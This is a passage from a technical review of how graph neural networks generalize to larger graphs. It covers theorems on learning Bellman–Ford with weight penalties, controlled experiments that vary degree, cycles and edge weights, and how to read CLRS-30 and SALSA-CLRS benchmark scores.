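The average is over all M nodes that the source can reach in the training graphs. The constant η is the penalty for each nonzero weight, and biases count as weights here.

Most of the training graphs are paths with K + 1 edges that start one step into the algorithm. The first edge has a whole-number weight a between 0 and 2K, one later edge has weight b, which is either 0 or 2K + 1, and all other edges have weight 0. The set also includes two very short paths and one graph with two rows of nodes, v₀ to v_K and u₀ to u_K. In that graph, edges along a row have weight 0, and edges from each node to the next position in the other row have weight 1. The source is v₀, so after K steps the correct distance is 0 for v_K and 1 for u_K. For K = 2 the set has fewer than 25 graphs, and its size grows roughly with the square of K.

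The proof counts nonzero weights. A network can implement Bellman–Ford with only mL + mK + K of them and have no training error. The rest of the proof shows that no network with fewer can have a low loss.

The shorter reason uses a path with one edge of weight 1, whose two nodes have correct distances 0 and 1. If the update function in some layer ignored its input, both nodes would have the same state after that layer. Because the graph is symmetric, their states would remain equal through every later layer, and at least one output would be wrong. Every update function must therefore have at least one nonzero entry in each of its m matrices, for a total of at least mL nonzero weights.

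The graph with two rows accounts for the others. Nodes v_K and u_K both have an edge of weight 0 and an edge of weight 1 from the previous position, and differ only in which edge comes from which row. A layer that ignores either the neighbours' states or the edge weights can't carry that difference one position further, so the network needs K layers that use both. In each of these layers, the first matrix of the message function needs two nonzero entries and each of the other matrices needs at least one, for a total of at least mK + K.

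A network that fails either test has an average error of at least 1/M, and Nerem and colleagues choose η small enough that this costs more than all the weights Bellman–Ford needs. A network with even one unnecessary weight pays an extra η. Near the minimum, every network therefore has exactly mL + mK + K nonzero weights, and however wide it is, each of its K active layers reduces to

new distance of v = μ · min over u of [ distance of u + ν · w(u,v) ],

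with one pair of numbers μ and ν per layer. The long paths then fix these numbers. Changing a shows how the network scales a distance over all K layers, and changing b shows how it scales an edge weight that enters at a later layer. Individual layers may still rescale, as long as later layers undo it.

For two steps, two layers and two matrices per function, the required number of nonzero weights is ten, which is also the size of the circuit that He and colleagues later extracted from a network trained this way.

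If the loss is within ε of its minimum, every output is within a fraction Mε of the correct K-step distance, on every graph the theorem covers. The theorem requires ε < η < 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)). In the case with ten weights and M = 50, for example, η must be below 0.001. A loss within 0.0002 of the minimum then keeps relative errors to at most 1 per cent, and any loss that meets the condition keeps them below 5 per cent. The condition can be checked without searching for the minimum loss, which is η times the required number of weights.

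The graphs covered can have any number of nodes and any degrees. Each graph's edge weights must be nonnegative and add up to less than the number that stands for infinity.

### Where the bad solutions go

Yehudai and colleagues prove that some networks fit small graphs with no training error but fail on large ones. This is consistent with the theorem of Nerem and colleagues, which uses a different loss and shows that all networks close to its minimum work on large graphs.

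The architecture removes one source of trouble, because the bad networks of Yehudai and colleagues need sum aggregation to count neighbours, and a minimum can't count them.

It does not remove every bad solution. Under one such rule, each node keeps the first finite distance that reaches it, which selects the path with the fewest edges and breaks ties by lower weight. This rule is wrong on the triangle s, a, b, but it fits every graph in the training set exactly because it is right on every path and on the graph with two rows, where no lower distance arrives later. A network with minimum aggregation can follow this rule on graphs with moderate distances, because its update function receives both the node's old distance and the new minimum and can learn to keep the old one if it is finite.

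Only the penalty excludes this network. Choosing between two distances takes more nonzero weights than passing on the minimum, so this network's loss is higher by at least η. Without the penalty, both networks have a loss of 0, so minimizing the loss on the training set does not favor Bellman–Ford.

The training graphs matter just as much, as the example with p = 2 showed. The network in that example has no more nonzero weights than a correct one, so penalizing the number of nonzero weights wouldn't rule it out.

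### What training reached

Gradient descent cannot use a count of nonzero weights, because the count doesn't change when a weight changes slightly. So in their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, and they measured error by squared differences. Their two-layer network had 64 hidden units. They added eight more paths to the theorem's graphs for K = 2, which made training converge more easily.

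The network with the penalty came close to the predicted form. In the first layer, the weight on distances and the weight on edges settled at the same value. In the second, the weight on edges approached 1 and the weight on distances approached the inverse of that value, which undoes the first layer's rescaling. Nerem and colleagues report that the network's loss, which now included a count of nonzero weights, met the theorem's condition.

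They then tested it on 200 graphs: cycles of three and four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.5. The final test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The gap was smaller on sparse random graphs with an average degree of 5. With the penalty, the error was 0.0036 at both 100 and 500 nodes. Without it, the error was 0.0202 at 100 nodes and 0.0242 at 500. Both networks had slightly lower errors at 1,000 nodes.

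The network without the penalty did not get worse as sparse graphs grew from 100 to 1,000 nodes, but it was much worse on the mixture that included cycles and dense graphs. Its problem may be dense graphs or short cycles rather than size, but the two test sets differ in several ways, and we can't tell from the scores which difference matters. The first-arrival rule also fitted the eight extra training graphs, because they were all paths.

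Graph size did affect the error when each network ran three times in a row. Without the penalty, the error grew about threefold over the three passes at 100 nodes and fivefold at 1,000. With the penalty, the error after three passes was 0.0022 at 100 nodes and nearly twice that at 1,000. Larger graphs with the same average degree have more nodes that are many edges from the source, which may explain the difference.

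### A condition for other algorithms

Wittig and colleagues look for a guarantee of this kind that does not depend on the details of one algorithm. They treat an input as a graph together with one of its nodes, and require a measure of distance between inputs with the following properties.

- For every radius r, some finite set of inputs comes within r of all inputs, including those on arbitrarily large graphs.
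- The steepness of each network with respect to this distance has an upper bound B that anyone can compute from the weights.
- The correct answer has a steepness of at most B*, and networks with B no greater than B* can approximate it as closely as desired.

The loss is the average absolute error plus η · max(0, B − B*), which penalizes a network for being steeper than the task requires. If every input is within r of a training example and the loss is low enough, the network is approximately correct on all inputs.

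The proof compares a new input with the nearest training input, which is within distance r. Between the two, the network's output changes by at most B·r and the correct answer by at most B*·r. The error on the new input is therefore at most (B + B*)·r plus the error on the training input. To keep the total below 0.1 when B* is 1, the theorem requires r = 0.1/12, or about 0.008. If covering all inputs at that radius takes 1,000 training examples, the loss must be below about 0.00003, because the loss is an average and the error on a single example can be 1,000 times as large.

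A network can succeed without meeting these conditions, as the edge-counting example showed. Wittig and colleagues call them "necessary" in the abstract on the conference website but "sufficient" in the current version of the paper, which is what the theorem proves.

The conditions hold for networks that use a mean, a minimum, a maximum or a suitably normalised sum. They fail for an ordinary sum on graphs with unlimited degrees. A minimum works because it depends only on which messages a node receives, not on how many neighbours send each one. If the messages lie in a limited range and small differences don't matter, there are only finitely many sets of messages to consider.

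That finite number can be enormous. Suppose distances and edge weights lie between 0 and 1, and differences below a tenth don't matter. Each neighbour can then take about 100 forms, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, possible sets of forms around a node. No one could build a training set that covered them all. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists, and they say that finding one may take a lot of computation.

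### Which tasks qualify

The conditions also imply that the correct answers have an upper limit over all inputs, since each answer lies within a fixed amount of one of finitely many others. This rules out full shortest-path distances, because a chain of nodes can be arbitrarily long. K-step distances can qualify if edge weights are bounded, because they are at most K times the largest weight.

In the 0–1 knapsack problem, each item has a size and a value, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a given capacity. Wittig and colleagues turn it into a shortest-path problem. Each node (i, j) stands for having considered the first i items and used j units of capacity. Leaving out the next item is an edge of weight 0, and taking it is an edge whose weight is minus the item's value. The length of the shortest path is then minus the best total value. With ten items, raising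 the capacity from 100 to 1,000 increases the graph from 1,112 nodes to 11,012, but the number of steps stays the same, so the guarantee covers the larger graph. It doesn't cover a list of 20 items, which needs more layers. The same approach works for other problems that dynamic programming can solve in a fixed number of stages, such as the edit distance between two strings of limited length.

PageRank, which scores web pages by the pages that link to them, is a weaker example. In the formula Wittig and colleagues use, all scores start at 1 and each node averages its neighbours' scores, so no score ever changes. The usual PageRank divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own degree, so the score at the centre of a star grows without limit as the star gets larger.

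They also list minimum spanning trees among the tasks their framework covers. A spanning tree connects all the nodes of a graph without cycles, and the task is to find the lowest possible total weight. A standard message-passing network can't do this. For example, a graph might have six nodes and an edge between every pair, with six edges of weight 1 and the rest of weight 10. The lowest total weight is 5 if the light edges form a ring, but 14 if they form two triangles, because one heavy edge has to join the triangles. In both graphs every node has two light and three heavy edges, so the network gives the same answer for both.

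Marking one node separates these two graphs, but Wittig and colleagues prove that a single mark is not enough in general. An architecture that in effect tries every node as the marked one can approximate the cost. But a tree on n nodes with weights of 1 has a cost of n − 1, which grows without limit. A guarantee for all sizes would therefore need a restriction, such as limiting the total weight or dividing the cost by the number of nodes.

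### Shortest paths from K + 1 graphs

For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues replace the impossibly large training set with K + 1 paths, and the count of nonzero weights with a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can minimise directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum and ε is below a half, the network computes every K-step distance x to within ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.1, a distance of 10 is off by at most 1.1.

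The smaller training set comes with a more restricted network. The network has exactly K layers, its aggregation handles a single number, and its update function receives only the minimum, not the node's old state. This rules out the first-arrival network described above, which needs the old state. The edge weights in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with K, so the method is easiest to use when K is small.

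Their experiments use two and three steps. After training on paths, networks predicted distances on random graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes. With the new penalty, the error on the most varied test set was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. Whether the average degree stayed constant or grew with the graph also made little difference. With an ordinary sum of absolute values as the penalty, errors were between 0.0053 and 0.0061.

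A penalty on squared weights gave average errors between 0.013 and 0.037. At most sizes, the standard deviation over the three training runs was about 0.05, larger than the average error. Three runs produce such figures when two do well and one does badly, so training with that penalty seems to find the right solution only some of the time.

In another test, Wittig and colleagues removed the mark on the source, and the error at 64 nodes rose from about 0.003 to between 0.84 and 0.97, depending on the test set. They prove that the task is impossible when the source is unmarked, so the networks should fail at every size. The networks did fail at 64, 256 and 1,024 nodes.

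### What the guarantees forecast

If the penalised loss on the training graphs is low enough, a researcher can use the theorem to predict the network's outputs on untested graphs without tracing a circuit. For example, if a two-layer network's loss guarantees an error of at most 1 per cent, then on the four-node graph the network must return 0 for s, between 1.98 and 2.02 for a, between 2.97 and 3.03 for b and between 6.93 and 7.07 for c. As with two exact Bellman–Ford updates, only nodes whose cheapest path needs more than two edges can be clearly wrong. The graph's degree, density and number of nodes don't affect the error bound.

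The guarantee weakens when the network runs repeatedly to cover longer paths. If each pass can be off by 1 per cent, three passes can be off by about 3 per cent. A two-step network needs 500 passes to cover a row with 1,000 edges, and the computed distance could then be about 145 times the true distance. To guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent after 500 passes, each pass must be accurate to about 0.01 per cent. Actual errors may partly cancel, as they seem to have done over three passes in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

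The forecast also holds only if training reaches the required loss, and neither theorem shows that gradient descent will reach it. The condition of Nerem and colleagues is especially strict. A single unnecessary weight of 0.000001 would barely change any output, but it adds η to the loss, which is more than the theorem permits. A network that misses the condition may therefore still be accurate. The unpenalised network, for example, was accurate to within about 2 per cent on sparse graphs. The proofs give no forecast for such a network, so researchers have to test it on graphs chosen to show what it learned.

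## Experiments that change one property of the graphs at a time

When a low training loss doesn't guarantee correct results on other graphs, researchers have to test which graphs a network fails on. Testing on larger graphs gives only a rough answer, because other properties change along with the number of nodes. Even in Erdős–Rényi graphs with a constant average degree, distances get longer and there are fewer triangles per node as the graphs grow. *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark with 21 datasets for seven graph algorithms, uses test graphs that are larger than the training graphs and also of a different kind, so either difference could explain a low score. In controlled experiments, researchers change one property and hold as many others constant as they can.

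### A frozen network supplies the answers

Yehudai and colleagues wanted a task that a network could certainly solve on graphs of every size. They used an untrained graph network with random weights, the teacher, to produce the correct answer for each graph, and trained a second network, the student, to reproduce those answers. The student had the same architecture but twice as many units per layer, so some setting of its weights matches the teacher on every graph. Both networks used sum aggregation and had one, two or three layers.

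In three of the four experiments, the training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and p = 0.3, which gives average degrees of about 12 to 15. The student's error on new graphs of the same kind was effectively zero.

| Training graphs | Test graphs | Average degree in the test | Error on the test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 nodes, p = 0.3 | 50–150 nodes, p = 0.3 | 15 to 45 | rises with size |
| 40–50 nodes, p = 0.3 | larger graphs, with p lowered from 0.3 to 0.15 | about 15 | much lower than with p fixed |
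| 40 to x nodes, p = 0.3, with x between 50 and 150 | 150 nodes, p = 0.3 | 45 | falls as x approaches 150 |
| 40–50 nodes, p = 0.3 | 100 nodes, p from 0.05 to 0.5 | 5 to 50 | lowest at p = 0.15 |

The last experiment separates degree from size most clearly, because every test graph has 100 nodes. The error was lowest where the average degree matched that of the training graphs, and higher on both sparser and denser graphs. Students also failed when trained on large graphs and tested on small ones. On 50-node graphs, the loss (on a logarithmic scale) was 1.87 after training on graphs with 90 to 100 nodes and 4.36 after training on graphs with 190 to 200. With p fixed at 0.3, the larger training graphs have average degrees near 58, about four times those of the test graphs.

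The same contrast appeared when the task was to count edges. On 100-node graphs, the average loss was about 1.8 million at p = 0.3 and about 5 at p = 0.15. But such averages are a poor guide to how a typical network performs. When students had to reproduce the teacher's output at each node, the average loss at p = 0.3 was 3,500 with a standard deviation of 9,240. A standard deviation that large over ten runs means that one run accounts for at least 70 per cent of the total loss.

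Adding one labelled graph of the larger, denser kind to the training set cut the average edge-counting loss from 1.9 million to 679. This fits the proofs, in which a few well-chosen examples can rule out many of the wrong solutions.

### Why deeper networks did worse

Students with more layers generalized less well. The same happened when networks had to predict the size of the largest clique, a group of nodes that are all joined to each other. The nodes were random points in a square, and an edge joined any two points closer than a given radius. When the number of points rose from between 40 and 50 to 100 and the radius stayed the same, the loss was 402 for one layer and 2,325 for three, though the three-layer figure varied greatly between runs. When Yehudai and colleagues shrank the radius to keep the average degree constant, the losses fell to 96 and 119. Some error is unavoidable on this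 task, because no network of fixed depth is likely to solve it at every size.

Their explanation is that deeper networks respond to finer patterns, so the large graphs contain more patterns that are missing from the small ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because with three layers almost every node in these random graphs has its own pattern. Even a new 45-node graph therefore consists mostly of patterns that never occurred in training, yet the three-layer students had almost no error on such graphs. They evidently handled new patterns that resembled the old ones, and their error depended on how different the new patterns were.

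Sum aggregation could also explain the failures. If a graph grows from 50 to 100 nodes with the edge probability p fixed, each node has about twice as many neighbours. In a network that only adds up neighbours' states, each layer then contributes a factor of about two, and the final sum over nodes contributes another. The output therefore grows about fourfold with one layer, eightfold with two and sixteenfold with three, and the effect of any small error in the weights grows with it. The experiments are consistent with both explanations. Repeating them with mean aggregation could help separate the two, because a mean doesn't grow with the number of neighbours but still distinguishes many patterns.

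### Constant degree and missing triangles

A message-passing network supplied the correct answers, so they could depend only on d-patterns. The experiments couldn't test tasks that depend on anything else. In the test with constant degree, the chance that two neighbours of a node are joined to each other fell from 0.3 to 0.15, but this had no direct effect on the correct answers.

*GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) included a task where it does matter. The software generates families of graphs made up of communities, which are groups of nodes with similar features and connection patterns. It has separate settings for the number of nodes, the average degree and the homophily, the share of edges that join nodes in the same community. To keep the average degree at d in a graph with n nodes, it sets the average edge probability to d/(n − 1).

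In one experiment, networks trained on graphs with 50 to 200 nodes were tested on graphs with 250 to 400 nodes and 550 to 700 nodes. One task was to identify each node's community. Most networks lost only about 2 per cent in accuracy on the larger graphs, which is expected if a node's own features and those of its neighbours are enough to identify its community.

The other task was to count the triangles in the graph. Only three of the architectures learned it on small graphs: GIN, a standard message-passing network with sum aggregation; GPS, which adds attention between all pairs of nodes; and Neural Sheaf Diffusion, which learns how to transform the information that passes along each edge. On larger graphs, GIN failed and the other two kept their accuracy. Neural Sheaf Diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs, so its success is established only up to 400 nodes.

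With the average degree ruled out, a likely cause of this failure is that the relation between degrees and triangles changes with graph size. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with average degree d, the expected number of triangles is about d³/6, whatever the graph's size. With an average degree of 6, graphs with 100 and 600 nodes both have about 36 triangles. A network that had learned to add 0.36 per node would correctly return 36 for the smaller graph but return 216 for the larger one. Message-passing networks can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles unless the nodes have distinguishing features, so GIN may well have relied on a correlation of this kind. Van Langendonck and colleagues say only that such networks seem to overfit to the sizes of the training graphs.

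They also took trained networks and shifted one property of the graphs at a time, changing the average degree by 4, the homophily by 0.1 or the number of nodes by 200. GIN was highly sensitive to changes in degree if its training graphs had few edges. Those graphs had average degrees between 1 and 5, so a shift of 4 is a large change. Raising the homophily made some networks less accurate if they had trained on graphs with low homophily, but more accurate if they had trained on graphs with medium homophily. A network trained on graphs where neighbours mostly belong to different communities may have learned to treat a neighbour's community as evidence against its own, and that rule becomes less accurate as homophily rises. A network's robustness therefore depends on its training graphs as well as its architecture.

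### Cycles in molecules

Collections of real graphs don't let researchers change one property at a time. For example, in the protein collection that Yehudai and colleagues used, one class makes up 42 per cent of the smaller half of the graphs and 90 per cent of the largest tenth. A difference in accuracy between these two groups may therefore come from the mix of classes rather than the size of the graphs.

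Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, gave the small and large test graphs the same mix of classes. Some earlier studies had found that graph networks handle larger graphs well, for example in physics simulations and in learning algorithms, while others had found that accuracy drops. Li, Koutra and Yan attribute this conflict mainly to different applications and different assumptions about how graphs change with size, so they measured the change directly in five collections of molecules and proteins.

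Their measure uses the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph's edges. A layer that averages over neighbours multiplies the node states by such a matrix, and the eigenvalues describe how much repeated multiplication weakens different variations across the graph. Eigenvalues can differ between graphs that have the same d-patterns. For example, they are 1, ⅔, ⅔, 0, 0 and −⅓ for the ring of six nodes, but 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for two triangles.

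In all five collections, the eigenvalue distributions of graphs of different sizes were 2.6 to 3.1 times as far apart as those of graphs of similar size. Li, Koutra and Yan then edited the graphs to find out why. This ratio rose when they removed edges to break the cycles, and fell when they inserted nodes into the small graphs' cycles to make them as long as those in large graphs. They conclude that large biological graphs differ from small ones partly in having longer cycles, and that d-patterns don't capture this difference.

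The absolute distances support this less well than the ratios do. In the first collection, a set of molecules called BBBP, lengthening the cycles barely changed the average distance between graphs of different sizes, which went from 0.00566 to 0.00565. The ratio fell because graphs of similar size moved further apart, from 0.00184 to 0.00211. The other four collections show the same pattern. Lengthening the cycles made size a weaker predictor of the eigenvalues without bringing small and large graphs closer together.

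All six networks in the comparison did worse on large graphs in all five collections. The table gives F1 scores for three of the networks, first on small test graphs and then on large ones. F1 scores run from 0 to 100, and both false alarms and misses lower them.

| Network | BBBP | BACE | PROTEINS | NCI1 | NCI109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, which ignores the edges | 90 → 56 | 61 → 21 | 36 → 22 | 36 → 3 | 36 → 5 |
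| GCN, a standard graph network | 91 → 69 | 64 → 29 | 72 → 41 | 55 → 29 | 61 → 30 |
| GIN | 88 → 67 | 57 → 23 | 75 → 50 | 62 → 44 | 62 → 33 |

The first row matters most for explaining the failures. A network that ignores edges can't respond to cycles or degrees, yet its scores also fell on larger graphs, so the node features, or their relation to the classes, must change with size too. When Li, Koutra and Yan trained on small graphs with lengthened cycles, scores on large graphs rose by an average of 4.5 points for GCN, but also by 2.3 points for the network that ignores edges. Their best method gives the network each node's average cycle length and uses it to weight the nodes. It raised GCN's average score on large graphs by 8.4 points, compared with an original gap of about 29 points between small and large graphs. Cycles may account for part of the failure, but most of it remains unexplained.

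### A few nodes with very many neighbours

The highest degree in a graph can grow even when the average degree stays constant. Yehudai and colleagues also trained networks to count edges in preferential-attachment graphs, where each new node adds four edges. Any large graph of this kind has an average degree of about 8, but its best-connected nodes gain neighbours as it grows. Networks with two or three layers, trained on graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, did worse as the test graphs grew to 500 nodes.

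*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein, 2026) varies this inequality directly. Its graph generator has separate settings for size, average degree, inequality of degrees and clustering, which is the chance that two neighbours of a node are joined. The neural networks learn how quantities change over time, such as the level of infection at each node in an epidemic. Their architecture copies the form of the true equations, in which a node's rate of change depends on its own state and on a sum over its neighbours. Each network trained on a single 64-node graph and was tested on graphs with up to 8,192 nodes.

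When degrees were fairly equal, the error barely rose with graph size, regardless of clustering. When degrees were very unequal, the error rose for four of the five systems, and clustering again made little difference. An exponent γ controls the inequality, with lower values making degrees more unequal. As a rough rule, the highest degree in such graphs grows like n to the power 1/(γ − 1), where n is the number of nodes. From 64 to 8,192 nodes, the highest degree therefore grows by a factor of about 80 at γ = 2.1, the most unequal setting in the study, and about 5 at γ = 3.9, the most equal.

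Laber and colleagues suggest that well-connected nodes reach states that never occurred in training. Their equations show how this can happen. In the model of brain activity, a node comes to rest at the value x for which

4x = 0.5 · tanh(x) + the sum of tanh(x(u)) over its neighbours u.

If each neighbour contributes 0.5, a node with 8 neighbours settles near 1.1 and one with 800 near 100. But in the epidemic model, x is the level of infection at a node and can't exceed 1, so with neighbours at 0.5 the same two nodes settle at 0.83 and just under 1. The epidemic network was also the one whose error stayed low on very unequal graphs.

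Someone who knew the equations could have predicted this difference between the two systems without running the larger graphs, but the same reasoning would not have worked for all five systems. In a model of chemical reactions, states don't grow with the degree either, but the error still rose on the most unequal graphs. The sum over neighbours may be a second source of error, since it also adds up the network's errors about each neighbour.

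In a network that learns shortest paths with minimum aggregation, extra neighbours can't raise a node's distance and their errors don't add up. This would explain why degree made so little difference in the experiments of Wittig and colleagues.

### Changing only the edge weights

For shortest paths, an experimenter can also keep the graph fixed and change only its edge weights. *Tropical Attention* (2025) distinguishes this shift, to values outside the training range, from a shift to longer inputs. For arithmetic and dynamic programming, it calls success on such values the clearest evidence that a model has learned the rule rather than a lookup table.

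Success on new values rules out a lookup table, but other rules remain possible. Multiplying all the weights in the four-node graph by 100 makes the correct distances from s 200 for a, 300 for b and 500 for c. The fewest-edges rule gives 200, 500 and 700, which is wrong, but it was already wrong on the original weights. On a tree, it is right for all weights. Only a change in the relative weights of competing paths can distinguish this rule from Bellman–Ford. If the weight of s–b in the four-node graph drops from 5 to 2, the path to b with the fewest edges also has the lowest total weight, and the two rules agree.

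### What a pattern of failures identifies

If a network's error changes with degree at constant size, but hardly with size at constant degree, its rule depends on degree in a way that the correct rule does not. Knowing this allows rough predictions about new graphs, but several rules can fit the same results. Both the edge counter with the extra term M · max(0, k − 3) and the least-L2-norm counter are exact on 3-regular graphs and wrong on 6-regular ones. Testing them on rings, where every node has degree 2, distinguishes them, because the first is still exact and the second overestimates by 5 per cent. Each further test narrows down the rule, provided the experimenter has thought of the property that matters.

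He and colleagues found that their network judged reachability by applying a cut-off to its own distance estimates. Larger graphs did not expose this shortcut, but raising the edge weights on one of the small graphs should, because some reachable nodes would then lie beyond the cut-off. Such errors would show that the network's answers depend on edge weights, which are irrelevant to reachability, but would not show why. Large weights could also disrupt a network that runs a breadth-first search alongside its distance calculation. He and colleagues could tell that their network used the cut-off because they had examined its parameters.

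## Benchmark scores on larger graphs and what they leave undecided

Benchmarks fix a set of tasks and test graphs so that researchers can compare networks, whereas controlled experiments change one property of the graphs at a time. The standard benchmark for learned algorithms is CLRS-30, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. Twelve are graph algorithms, and the benchmark represents the inputs to the others as graphs too. In sorting, for instance, each item of the list becomes a node.

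A network trains on 1,000 examples with 16 nodes each and is tested on 32 examples with 64 nodes each. Each example includes "hints", a record of the algorithm's variables after each step. During training, the network predicts the hints as well as the answer. During testing, it gets no correct hints and continues from its own predictions, but it runs for as many steps as the algorithm took.

CLRS-30 leaves out tasks with numerical answers, because their scores would depend on how a network represents numbers. For shortest paths, the network predicts each node's predecessor, the node before it on the path from the source. The score is the share of predecessors it predicts correctly.

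The final answers can't show which algorithm a network runs. All sorting algorithms return the same list, and Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm (which settles the distance of one node at a time, nearest first) return the same predecessors. The hints differ between algorithms, but training on them doesn't always help. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) trained GIN on Dijkstra's algorithm with and without hints. On random graphs with 80 nodes, it scored 62.4 per cent with hints and 89.8 per cent without.

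SALSA-CLRS extends CLRS-30 to much larger graphs. CLRS-30 lets every node exchange messages with every other node, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. SALSA-CLRS sends messages only along the graph's own edges. Its six tasks include breadth-first search, depth-first search and shortest paths. The training graphs are sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs with at most 16 nodes, while the test graphs have up to 1,600. The test graphs also include small-world graphs, which are rings of locally connected nodes with a few edges rewired at random, and Delaunay graphs, which connect random points in the plane into triangles.

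### The best scores so far

The best network in the original CLRS-30 comparison averaged 50.84 per cent on the 64-node tests. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report 96.64 per cent in *FloydNet*. Their network keeps a state for every pair of nodes instead of every node, and updates the state of (i, k) by combining the states of (i, j) and (j, k) for all j. The best network in the original comparison struggled with depth-first search, among other tasks. *GraphIR* (2026) reports 94.68 per cent on depth-first search for an architecture that an automated search optimised for that task, but the same architecture averages 89.21 per cent over the 30 tasks.

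Differences of a few points between papers don't mean much. An older network, Triplet-GMPNN, averages 80.04 per cent in the comparison by Yu and colleagues and 75.98 per cent in *GraphIR*. The test set is also small, with 32 graphs per task, so the scores are only rough estimates if errors tend to fall in the same graphs.

### Right nodes and right graphs

A network that scores 97 per cent per node can get far fewer than 97 per cent of graphs entirely right. Suppose a network gets each node right with probability 0.99, and errors at different nodes are independent. It then gets every node right in about 85 per cent of 16-node graphs (0.99¹⁶), but in only about 53 per cent of 64-node graphs (0.99⁶⁴). At 0.97 per node, the figure for 64-node graphs is 14 per cent. The whole-graph score falls with size even though the network is equally reliable at every node, so the fall alone is no evidence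 that larger graphs are harder for it.

The table shows both scores Minder and colleagues measured for GIN on breadth-first search in Erdős–Rényi graphs. The third column gives the whole-graph score expected if errors were independent.

| Nodes in the graph | Nodes right | Whole graphs right if errors were independent | Whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.6% | 73% | 84.3% |
| 160 | 99.3% | 33% | 57.5% |
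| 800 | 98.0% | below 0.001% | 2.2% |
| 1,600 | 98.0% | below 0.001% | 0.1% |

The whole-graph scores are higher than they would be if errors at different nodes were independent, so the errors must cluster in some of the graphs. One reason may be that a mistake at one node causes mistakes at the nodes that depend on it. The scores are also averages over five training runs, and a weak run adds many errors on graphs that a better run gets right.

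The right score depends on the question. The last row is evidence against the network executing breadth-first search, because an average of 32 nodes per graph are wrong and the real algorithm would get all of them right. The node score is more useful for finding the cause, since researchers can check which nodes are wrong and what they have in common.

### One network on seven tasks

He and colleagues used the SALSA-CLRS framework to train a single message-passing network with maximum aggregation on seven graph tasks. All the graphs were Erdős–Rényi graphs. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, the validation graphs had 16, and the test graphs had 80, five times as many as the largest training graphs.

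| Task | Validation, 16 nodes (%) | Test, 80 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90 | 98.25 |
| Depth-first search | 70.73 | 36.42 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.37 | 81.50 |
| Bellman–Ford | 93.75 | 82.55 |
| Prim's algorithm (minimum spanning tree) | 81.15 | 48.18 |
| Articulation points | 94.63 | 97.42 |
| Bridges | 78.68 | 88.22 |

The two largest drops are in tasks that the network had not mastered at 16 nodes. It scored only 71 per cent on depth-first search at that size, so it had not learned the algorithm, and its 36 per cent on larger graphs doesn't show a learned algorithm failing to generalise. Guessing is also harder on larger graphs because their nodes have more neighbours. A random choice of neighbour as a node's predecessor is correct about 25 per cent of the time in the 16-node graphs and about 15 per cent in the 80-node graphs.

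The two rises are misleading for a similar reason. An articulation point is a node whose removal would split the graph. If the graphs are connected, as they are in SALSA-CLRS, then at the edge probability He and colleagues used for this task, about 18 per cent of nodes are articulation points in 16-node graphs but only about 5 per cent in 80-node graphs. A network that always answered "no" would therefore score about 82 per cent on the small graphs and 95 per cent on the large ones. Compared with that baseline, the trained network does worse on the larger graphs, avoiding about 70 per cent of the baseline's errors at 16 nodes but only about half at 80.

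Bridges, the edges whose removal would split the graph, become rare even faster. By the same calculation, always answering "no" would score about 85 per cent at 16 nodes and 97 per cent at 80. If the reported accuracy is the share of edges classified correctly, the network does worse than this constant answer at both sizes. A score that accounts for the rare class, such as F1, would have shown both problems.

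### Seven explanations for a drop

Even a real drop has several possible causes. The table lists seven, each with a test that could separate it from the others.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned a wrong rule | Run small graphs on which the candidate rules disagree | The errors match the answers of a rival rule |
| The rule is right but runs for too few steps | Let the same network run longer | Nodes far from the source become correct |
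| Small errors add up over the steps | Start every step from the correct intermediate state | Each single step is almost always right |
| Values leave the trained range | Multiply all edge weights by the same number, which leaves the correct paths unchanged | The chosen paths change |
| Local surroundings are new | Change the degrees but keep the number of nodes and steps | Errors follow the degrees |
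| The output layer is faulty | Keep the network fixed and train a new output layer on its states from large graphs | Accuracy recovers on other large graphs |
| Several answers are correct | Accept every valid answer | The score recovers |

The test for a wrong rule could compare Prim's algorithm with Dijkstra's. Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree by repeatedly adding the lightest edge that reaches a new node, while Dijkstra's adds the node with the smallest total distance from the source. On a triangle with s–a of weight 2, a–b of weight 2 and s–b of weight 3, Prim's algorithm makes a the predecessor of b and Dijkstra's makes it s. If the network from He and colleagues answered s on the Prim task, it would be mixing up the two rules. This is a real possibility because they found that the circuits for these tasks overlap.

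In the standard tests, the network runs for as many steps as the real algorithm needed, so a drop in scores is unlikely to come from too few steps. But the number of steps also gives the network information it wouldn't have in practice. One of the SALSA-CLRS tasks is to find a node's eccentricity, its distance to the farthest other node. The reference algorithm sends a message out through the graph and waits for the replies, so the number of steps it takes is about twice the eccentricity. A network could get the answer by counting its steps and dividing by two, without using the graph. Running it for a few extra steps would reveal this, because its answer would go up.

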